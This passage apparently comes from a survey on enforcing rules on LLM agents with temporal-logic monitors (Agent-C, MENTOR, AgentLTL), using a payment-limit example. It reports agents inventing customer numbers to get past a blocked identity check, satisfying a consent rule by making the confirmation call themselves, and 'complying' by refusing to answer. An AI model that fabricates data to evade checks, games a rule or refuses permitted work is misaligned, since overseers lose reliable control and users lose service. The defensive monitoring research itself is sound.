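| Violating | $\mathsf F(\neg\mathit{order}\wedge(\mathit{medical}\vee(\mathit{personal}\wedge\neg\mathsf F\,\mathit{destroyed})))$ |

Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas, and the firm's run satisfies the last. Governatori had anticipated this kind of answer and considered it useless, because people must first use legal reasoning to work out which runs are illegal, and the formula only records their result. A monitor needs only that recorded result, so plain LTL is good enough for a short, stable set of rules. But if the court-order exception changes, somebody has to redo the reasoning and rewrite all three formulas. The repair also needs a deadline,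 as Alechina and colleagues note.

The company can write its own repair duty in LTL by giving each rule a proposition that marks its breach. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) traces this idea through earlier work and reports that numbering breaches by rule is enough to handle some contrary-to-duty cases. If $\mathit{breach}_3$ means "the agent paid a sanctioned supplier", the duty is $\mathsf G(\mathit{breach}_3\to\mathsf F_{[0,10]}\,\mathit{reported})$. The monitor raises an alarm at the breach and checks the report separately.

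Repair duties can cause problems in systems that automatically give priority to the more specific rule. "If the agent pays a sanctioned supplier, it must report this" is more specific than "the agent must not pay a sanctioned supplier", so such a system could treat the reporting duty as an exception and drop the ban. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) warns that specificity can interfere in this way with recognizing that an agent has broken a rule. The company should therefore set its priorities by hand.

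Repair duties are also hard to test because a well-behaved agent seldom triggers them. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) solves this by forcing an agent to make a particular move and then checking whether the repair duty holds from that point. A company could similarly start a test run just after a simulated payment to a sanctioned supplier.

### Priorities and repairs on a robot arm

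In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) tested priorities and repair duties together. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, and a rule forbids the centre cell. If the cube visits a yellow checkpoint without having crossed the centre, a sign turns green and a higher-priority rule permits the centre. If the cube is in the centre illegally, a repair duty requires the arm to push it out. The planner has to infer the cube's position from camera images.

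The agent adapted to the context, moving the cube into the centre at 7.4% of opportunities while the rule forbade this and at 53.5% while the green sign permitted it. But it followed the rules throughout in only 64.7% of 400 runs. With the cube's true position, the same rules and planner reached 93%, so most of the failures came from perception. A safety margin around the cube raised the rate from 64.7% to 88.7%. In 68 of the 129 cases where the repair duty applied (53%), the cube was not in the centre.

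Waldner and colleagues also scored the same runs under different readings of the centre-cell rule. The table shows the strictest and the most lenient:

| Agent | Reached the goal | No part of the cube ever enters the centre | The cube's midpoint never rests in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | 99.8% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| Treats a breach as a cost | 95.8% | 44.8% | 68.0% |
| Rejects plans with a predicted breach | 66.2% | 65.5% | 97.8% |

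Compliance differs by up to 32 percentage points between the two readings, although the rule and the agent's behaviour are the same in both. The company would face a similar choice if the agent sent money on Monday, sanctions began on Tuesday, and the money reached Northgate on Wednesday. Whether the agent broke the rule would depend on whether the company counts the day the money was sent or the day it arrived.

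A further experiment withdrew permissions during the run. In 152 of 400 runs, the cube was in the centre when a new rule arrived, and in 112 of these it had been there legally until then. Under the repair duty, the agent got the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. A payment is harder to reverse than a push, so if a supplier comes under sanctions, the company may need a duty to recall any transfer still on its way.

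### Privacy rules that depend on context

Privacy law offers a more detailed model. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that sharing information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the context in which people gave it. A doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses part of this theory in temporal logic. Its norms refer to the person the information is about, the way it is sent, and what people did before or must do afterwards.

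DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, extended this work to large parts of two US laws, one on financial privacy (GLBA) and one on health privacy (HIPAA). The main formula is

$$\mathsf G\,\forall p\,\forall q\,\forall m.\;\Big(\mathit{send}(p,q,m)\to\bigvee_i\varphi_i^{+}\wedge\bigwedge_j\varphi_j^{-}\Big)$$

The formula means that at every step, for every sender $p$, recipient $q$ and message $m$, if $p$ sends $m$ to $q$, then at least one permitting norm allows the transmission and the transmission meets every restricting norm. A permitting norm might let a hospital share records for treatment, and a restricting norm might require a notice to the customer.

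This structure suits payments well. The permitting norms would cover approvals, emergencies, court orders and refunds, and the restricting norms would include the ban on paying sanctioned suppliers. A new reason to pay can be added as another permitting norm without accidentally overriding the sanctions. A payment with no listed reason is forbidden by default, so an omitted reason causes a false alarm instead of a missed breach.

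Temporal logic alone also cannot express everything in the two laws. DeYoung and colleagues had to add clock times for duties such as an annual notice. They had to add purposes because HIPAA permits some disclosures only for treatment, payment or health care operations. They also needed formulas that refer to themselves. Under GLBA, for instance, a firm that receives data from a bank may pass it on only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. They left out sections that do not regulate specific actions, such as one requiring agencies to set "appropriate standards" for security.

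Some clauses can be expressed but are hard to monitor. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* cites a GLBA clause that requires a bank that shares customer data to notify the customer, either before or after. Without a deadline, this clause has the same problem as the invoice rule.

Some critics reject the theory itself as a basis for law. Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that it would systematically favour companies that want more data. The formal version does not address this criticism, because it enforces whatever norms somebody has written down. If a company derived its permitting norms from what its agent usually does, those norms would also permit whatever the agent routinely does wrong.

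### Making traffic law measurable

A formula that depends on context is of little use if nobody can measure the context. The German traffic code lifts its ban on passing on the right when traffic is dense, but does not define "dense" numerically. Esterle and colleagues count traffic as dense if at least eight other vehicles are within 20 metres. The code also requires a "substantially higher" speed for overtaking. German courts have set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h, and Esterle and colleagues use the same figure for cars because they found no other.

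They then checked the formulas against recorded traffic. This is an easy way to test the translation, because a formula that almost every driver violates probably contains an error. About 1% of vehicles at a German merging point broke the rule on alternate merging. In about a quarter of lane changes, the driver did not keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind. The recordings cannot show whether a court would agree with the thresholds. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes several other translations of traffic law into temporal logic, and each requires choosing such thresholds.

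Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked with a law firm and a car manufacturer to formalise a larger set of rules, 111 in all, for motorway driving. The rules required more than 600 terms. The team could define 62% of the rules completely. The rest depend on terms they could define only partly or not at all. Their paper appears in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023).

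Their treatment of the word "generally" is especially useful. Drivers must generally keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Nobody can list every exception, but some cases are clear. The rule does not apply in a convoy, and it surely applies outside a convoy at more than 10 metres per second. Westhofen and colleagues therefore write two versions of the rule:

- The driver surely complies if the distance is large enough in every situation except a convoy.
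- The driver surely violates the rule if the distance is too small, there is no convoy, and the speed is above 10 metres per second.

A driver who follows too closely at 5 metres per second, outside a convoy, gets neither verdict. The company could treat payments to Northgate the same way. A payment certainly complies if a manager has approved Northgate and there are no sanctions. It certainly violates the rule if there are sanctions, or if there is no approval, no court order, no refund to make and no report of an emergency. The company would refer any other payment to a person.

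### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of clear cases and doubtful ones around it, and later called this the "open texture" of rules. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so no finite list of conditions settles every case in advance.

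Lon Fuller replied in the same year with a harder example, a working military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but the rule's purpose is presumably to keep the park quiet and safe. If Fuller is right, it can be doubtful whether a rule applies even to something its wording clearly covers.

The difficulty affects every formalism in this section, since priorities, deontic operators and permitting norms all rely on conditions that somebody has listed. It also affects detectors. In an example from Westhofen and colleagues, an engineer trains a camera system only on vehicles with wheels, while a lawyer's definition of a vehicle includes some without wheels.

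Most payments are routine, so a rule that settles only the clear cases, 98% of the total, still saves a lot of work. The argument for such a rule is weaker on safety, because fraud and emergencies are concentrated among the other 2%.

A second reply is to send doubtful cases to a person, but the software then has to detect which cases are doubtful. Roller skates are easy to flag because they meet only part of the definition of a vehicle. Fuller's truck meets all of it, so the software would not flag the truck as doubtful. The refund to Northgate likewise meets every condition for a forbidden payment. Treating it as forbidden is a tolerable error, since the alarm brings in a person. But a payment that meets every condition for a permitted one and still defeats the rule's purpose gets no review. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the "surely complies" version narrow and by reviewing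 a random sample of the payments that it permits.

### Letting a language model judge the context

A language model can take account of circumstances that nobody listed. The labelling function of Alamdari and colleagues receives the whole history, so its output can depend on context. The company could define a proposition *acceptable*, meaning "a reasonable manager would allow this payment in these circumstances", and replace all its exceptions with the single rule $\mathsf G(\mathit{large}\to\mathit{acceptable})$. The model might then label the refund acceptable without a special rule for refunds.

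But the formula now expresses almost none of the company's policy. The monitor can establish only that the model labelled every large payment the agent made as acceptable. Whether those labels are correct depends entirely on the detector, so the difficulty is now in making the detector accurate.

When real emergencies are rare, a model can accept more false ones than real ones, even if it judged emergencies as accurately as the best labellers judge concrete facts. Suppose 5 of 1,000 large payments to unapproved suppliers are real emergencies. A model that recognises all 5 but wrongly accepts 2% of the others accepts about 20 more, so four out of five accepted emergencies are false. Fraud makes this worse, because the evidence for an emergency often comes from the supplier who wants the money.

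Alternatively, the model can write a policy for each task, which a fixed program then enforces. For the instruction "buy pumps for the flooded warehouse today", the policy might permit one payment of up to €12,000 to a pump supplier before midnight. If the model writes the policy before the agent opens any emails, a supplier's email cannot change it. A manager can also read the policy before it takes effect. But the model has to write the policy without knowing what the agent will find, such as a supplier that has only larger pumps for €13,000.

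Language models still make mistakes when they translate a stated rule into a formula. A model that writes a policy for a new task must also decide what the rule should be. If it chooses the wrong rule, even a formula that expresses that rule perfectly can permit the wrong payment.

For ordinary detectors, the company could let a model's labels add restrictions but never remove them. Exceptions need a different safeguard because they remove restrictions. The company can keep the sanctions rule and an absolute spending cap in fixed code, and let the model propose exceptions within those limits for a manager to confirm. In the example above, the manager would check about 25 proposals per 1,000 payments, of which 5 would be genuine exceptions.

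## Enforcing the rule and stating what the guarantee covers

After a verdict, the software can ask a manager to confirm the payment, block the call, repair it so that it complies, or let it through and log the violation for later review. Blocking and repairing are possible only if the monitor checks the call before the tool runs. If the agent neglects a duty, such as paying an invoice, there is no call to block or repair, so the monitor can only remind the agent or tell a person.

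### Choosing a response

The best response depends on how easily the company can undo the action and how often the alarm is false. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $L$ the loss if a real violation goes through, $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless call, and $h$ the cost of asking a person. On average, logging costs $pL$, blocking costs $(1-p)c$, and asking costs $h$. With $c$ at €100 and $h$ at €20, three alarms call for three different responses:

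| Alarm | $p$ | $L$ | Log only | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment over the limit, which the bank can cancel until tonight | 40% | €30 | **€12** | €20 | €60 |
| Instant transfer over the limit | 40% | €3,000 | €1,200 | **€20** | €60 |
| Instant transfer to an account on the sanctions list | 99% | €20,000 | €19,800 | €20 | **€1** |

Logging works only if somebody reads the log before the bank's deadline. Asking works only while managers have time to read the questions.

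The software can repair an action only if a compliant alternative exists. On day 24, when Northgate has received €7,500 and the agent proposes another €3,000, the software could cut the payment to €2,500 or postpone it to day 33. Both versions comply, but if the limit exists so that somebody reviews a supplier before it gets more than €10,000, the software has bypassed that review. Repair is safer for rules about the order of steps, because the missing step is usually what the company wanted.

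Stopping can also do damage. *AgentLTL* warns that ending a run in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the agent has cancelled an order with Eastbrook and the monitor then blocks the replacement order from Northgate, the company has no pumps. The monitor should therefore check both steps before the agent takes the first.

A blocked agent may also look for another way to do the same thing. In an experiment by Dantas and colleagues on τ-bench, the simulated shop and airline, a safety layer blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They invented customer numbers to get past the identity check, failed, and tried again. The experiment used only two open-weight models and nobody has replicated its figures, but it is a reason to offer the agent a permitted next step instead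 of just refusing.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that rejects a forbidden call before it leaves the model. It works in four steps:

1. A developer writes the rule in a small language with predicates such as "before" and "after". One rule for the shop requires that before the agent reads an order, it has looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer.
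2. A program translates the rule into first-order logic. With $P$ for reading an order, $P'$ for the lookup and $\varphi$ for the conditions on the two calls, the result is $\forall t\,(\mathit{call}_t=P\to\exists t'<t\,(\mathit{call}_{t'}=P'\wedge\varphi))$.
3. When the model has written a call, Agent-C adds it to the list of past calls. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then checks whether any continuation of this list satisfies the rule.
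4. If one does, the call runs. If none does, Agent-C deletes the call from the model's output and has the model write another. With commercial models, which don't give access to the necessary probabilities, it sends the whole prompt again. After a fixed number of failures, it adds an error message to the prompt.

The solver's test is the one that Bauer and colleagues use for "violated", except that these rules can compare arguments and stored data.

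Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They added 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which the simulated customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Each cell shows the result without and with Agent-C:

| Agent and setting | Follows the policy | Follows it and completes the task | Causes harm in adversarial tasks |
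|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 13.7% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% | 5.9% → 0% |

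The agents completed more tasks with the rule enforced than without it, so enforcement does not always have the drawback that Dantas and colleagues describe. The effect depends on the method, since Qwen3-32B's completion rate in the shop fell from 25.5% to 9.6% when a language model called DynaGuard judged each call instead. Agent-C's checks did slow Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds per ordinary task.

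The completion figures are less certain than the rest because they differ between the two versions of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. The conference abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C an overall completion rate of 69.3%, while the longer paper gives 75.2%. Both report a gain of about three points.

### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the calls recorded so far comply and Agent-C allows another call, the longer list also complies. Every session that ends normally therefore complies. A session that ends with a duty still unmet gets an error marker, and the theorem does not cover it.

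This theorem predicts the 100% in the table. That result is good evidence that the software works as designed, but it measures only whether the recorded calls followed the written rule. The forbidden outcome can still occur in at least three ways.

The written rule may not match the policy. Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the policy text. The handwritten rule for reading a customer's details requires the customer number that the lookup returned. The generated rule, as printed, accepts any customer number once some lookup has succeeded, so an agent that has identified one customer could read another's details. Kamath and colleagues call both rules correct, and agents scored 100% with either set, so the difference did not show up in the scores.

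The record may be false. The shop's policy requires the customer's consent before the agent changes an order. Agent-C treats a call to the tool *action_confirmed* as that consent, but the agent itself makes the call, so it can satisfy the rule without asking the customer. In the Northgate example, this would be like letting the payment agent fill in the manager's approval.

The data may change after the check. Agent-C reads facts such as an order's owner through functions that the tool developers supply, and it assumes that no other process changes the data in the meantime. Suppose Northgate has received €4,000, and two sessions each propose paying it another €4,000 at the same moment. Each check computes a total of €8,000 and passes, so Northgate receives €12,000 in all.

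The harm column is more informative than the conformance column because it counts specific harmful call sequences that Kamath and colleagues listed for each adversarial task. However, they wrote both the tasks and the rules, and there are only 34 tasks. Even if the tasks were a random sample of attacks, finding no harm in any of them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true harm rate of up to about 8%.

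Agent-C also starts each session with an empty list of calls. To enforce the 30-day limit, the company would have to supply a function that returns Northgate's total from the accounting system.

### Blocking with advice

*MENTOR*, which sits between an agent and its tools, starts from a company's written manual. A language model translates the manual into LTL rules about the order of tool calls and separate constraints on their arguments. A second model writes test traces and labels each as compliant or not, and the two models revise the rules and labels until they agree or reach a limit. The designers state that agreement does not prove the translation correct.

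A program then turns the LTL rules into a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. At each position, the program marks the tools that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable if called, and the tools that would bring an unmet obligation closer to completion.

The main example is a travel manual. The agent must check the distance before booking, must not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and economy is full. If the agent starts by trying to book a train, MENTOR refuses, shows it the relevant line of the manual, and suggests checking the distance first. The distance turns out to be 700 km, so the agent tries to book a business-class flight. MENTOR blocks this because there is no mention of urgency in the request, and a solver finds the nearest permitted arguments, the same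 flight in economy. The agent cannot end the session while the booking is outstanding, unless it reaches a preset number of calls.

The tests counted a task as solved only if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. In four settings, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's share of tasks solved by 14 to 27 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 3 to 14. The standard errors are between 5 and 8 points, so the smallest gains may be chance. On a separate set of banking tasks, Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76%. Where Llama ignored the written advice, a second version of MENTOR helped by preventing the model from writing the names of forbidden tools.

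None of these figures is 100%, partly because they also count tasks that the agent failed to complete. They are still a harder test than Agent-C's conformance score, because the benchmarks' own evaluators do not use the rules that MENTOR derived from the manual. An error in the translation can therefore lower the result.

MENTOR assumes that the translated manual is correct, and so are the labels that a model assigns to the request and to free-text results. If the model wrongly labels "I'd like to get there soon" as urgent, the agent may book business class, and every later check will apply the rules correctly to a wrong label. MENTOR also has no control over what the agent writes to people, and its designers exclude tasks that require a conversation, so it does not cover approvals that a manager gives by chat.

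### One rule for scoring, blocking and training

In *AgentLTL*, a procedure is a list of constraints with weights, and a run's score is

$$C=1-\frac{\text{total weight of the broken constraints}}{\text{total weight of all constraints}}$$

The same list of constraints can score a finished run, block calls during a run, or serve as a reward in training. During a run, the program adds each proposed call to the trace and blocks the call if the resulting trace definitely breaks a constraint. It waits until the end of the run to check constraints such as "every search is eventually cited".

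Elkoussy and Perez, who designed AgentLTL, compared two ways of blocking on seven models. "Block-and-warn" refuses a call once but allows it if the agent repeats it unchanged. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same constraint. These are the average scores for four of the models:

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
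| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |

Block-and-warn helped five of the seven models. Three of them did worse under soft-block than with no enforcement, because a run that ends early leaves the remaining steps undone. But block-and-warn doesn't work as a spending limit, because an agent that persists can still make the payment.

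Training on the score raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.562 to 0.775 on the full benchmark, and its share of correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, its share of correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. The trained model still breaks rules, so blocking is still necessary, though training can reduce the number of blocked calls.

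An average score also doesn't show which rule was broken. If the €10,000 limit has a weight of 1 out of 20, an agent that breaks only the limit scores 0.95. Using one specification for everything keeps evaluation and training consistent, as Elkoussy and Perez intend, but a mistake in the specification then affects both, and the trained agent scores well for repeating the mistake.

AgentLTL takes typed tool calls and their results as given. In the main tests, the tools do simple arithmetic and return unambiguous results, and a program derives each constraint from a correct reference run. A company has no reference run for next month's payments, so its staff would have to write the constraints.

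A further test shows that a rule can hold for the wrong reason. The rule required every name and number in an agent's answer to appear in some tool result. Stricter instructions raised compliance, but mostly because agents refused to answer, and a refusal contains no names to check.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a scale from medicine, to rate the certainty of the field's nine main claims. None got the highest rating, and seven got the lowest, "very low", which means that further studies would probably find substantially different figures. The claim that temporal rules achieve 100% conformance in closed settings is among the seven, because it depends on two studies in narrow domains. The rating applies to the measured figure and what it implies in other settings, not to Agent-C's theorem, whose certainty doesn't depend on how many people have tested it.

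They also found that verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, and that no system is at once sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the requirements without making the agent less useful. One person did the review's original screening, and when three authors later repeated the search, they unanimously accepted ten earlier studies that the review had missed.

### The case for formal guarantees and the case against

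*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes guarantees of this kind for AI in general. Each guarantee has three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For the payment agent, the world model would describe every way money can reach a supplier, and the specification would be the €10,000 limit.

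Proofs are attractive because they cover every case the model allows, including attacks no tester thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares this aim with safety standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong.

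*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names these as the two most substantive critiques on record. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied to Dickson in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepted most of Dickson's specific points but not the conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems with much more mathematical ability, so the past record of formal methods may be a poor guide. The 2024 paper offers an answer to Hatfield-Dodds, which is that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification and, where it is uncertain, should allow for more possible effects than really exist.

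This answer works for a spending limit, because the relevant part of the world is a list of payment routes and the company can close any route it doesn't understand. A rule against harm needs a different answer, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Hatfield-Dodds's question is also part of the answer, since a specification has to come from a list of what could go wrong.

Later work has mostly sought narrower guarantees. *Containment Verification* (2026) leaves the AI model unverified and proves properties of the software layer that passes on the model's actions. These properties hold however the model behaves, but only if every outside effect goes through that layer. The guarantee excludes properties such as honesty, which depend on the meaning of the model's output, and the formal model omits timing and simultaneous requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts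 that AI coding agents will make verified software much cheaper.

Proofs have already become easier to produce. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Readers can trust the result without reading the proof, as long as the theorem statement is the right one. This is easy to confirm for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement concerns numbers that Lean can define exactly. Lean has no such definition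 of "a manager approved Northgate". In a proof about payments, another program supplies the value of *approved*. The obstacle is therefore more often establishing what a proof is about than producing it.

### An audit of the Northgate limit

The company can apply the same narrowing. It takes the bank credentials away from the agent and gives them to a small program, the gateway, which alone can send payments. The gateway adds each proposed amount to the supplier's 30-day total and reserves the money before it checks another request, so two simultaneous payments cannot both use the same remaining allowance. A model could write this program together with a proof that it never releases a payment that breaks the formula. Everything outside the program remains an assumption, which the company can test but not prove:

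| | Assumption | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The formula means what the managers mean | Managers mark 20 short traces as allowed or forbidden, and a program compares the formula's verdicts. At least one trace must trigger each part of the rule. |
| Log | Every payment has the right amount, date, status and transaction number | A program compares the log with the bank statement every day. |
| Detectors | Only managers can create an approval, and all of a supplier's accounts count towards one total | A tester tries to approve a supplier from the agent's account. Two people check the grouping of 300 accounts; if they find no error, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. |
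| Visibility | Money cannot reach a supplier except through the gateway | A tester with the agent's permissions tries to pay Northgate by gift card, through a website and through another company. |
| Horizon | Totals survive restarts and new sessions | On a test copy, the tester requests €6,000, restarts the gateway and requests €6,000 again, then repeats the test with two simultaneous requests. |
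| Context | The listed exceptions are the right ones | A person reviews a random sample of permitted payments each month, and a lawyer reviews the list when the law changes. |

The gateway should also react when an assumption fails. The monitor by Xiao and colleagues blocks the agent's next step after a failed assumption, as it does after a violation. If the daily comparison finds a payment missing from the log, the company cannot rely on any "no violation" result since the last successful comparison. The gateway should then hold payments to unapproved suppliers until somebody corrects the totals.

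The proof is only as reliable as the assumptions together. If each of the six has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is at least 88%, however their failures are related. With that in mind, the company can state its guarantee in one sentence:

> The agent pays no unapproved supplier more than €10,000 in any 30 days unless a listed exception applies, provided that five conditions hold: the formula matches the limit that the managers mean; the log and the detectors give the correct amount, date, beneficiary and approval for every payment; money can reach suppliers only through the gateway; the totals stay correct through restarts and simultaneous requests; and the listed exceptions are the ones the company wants.
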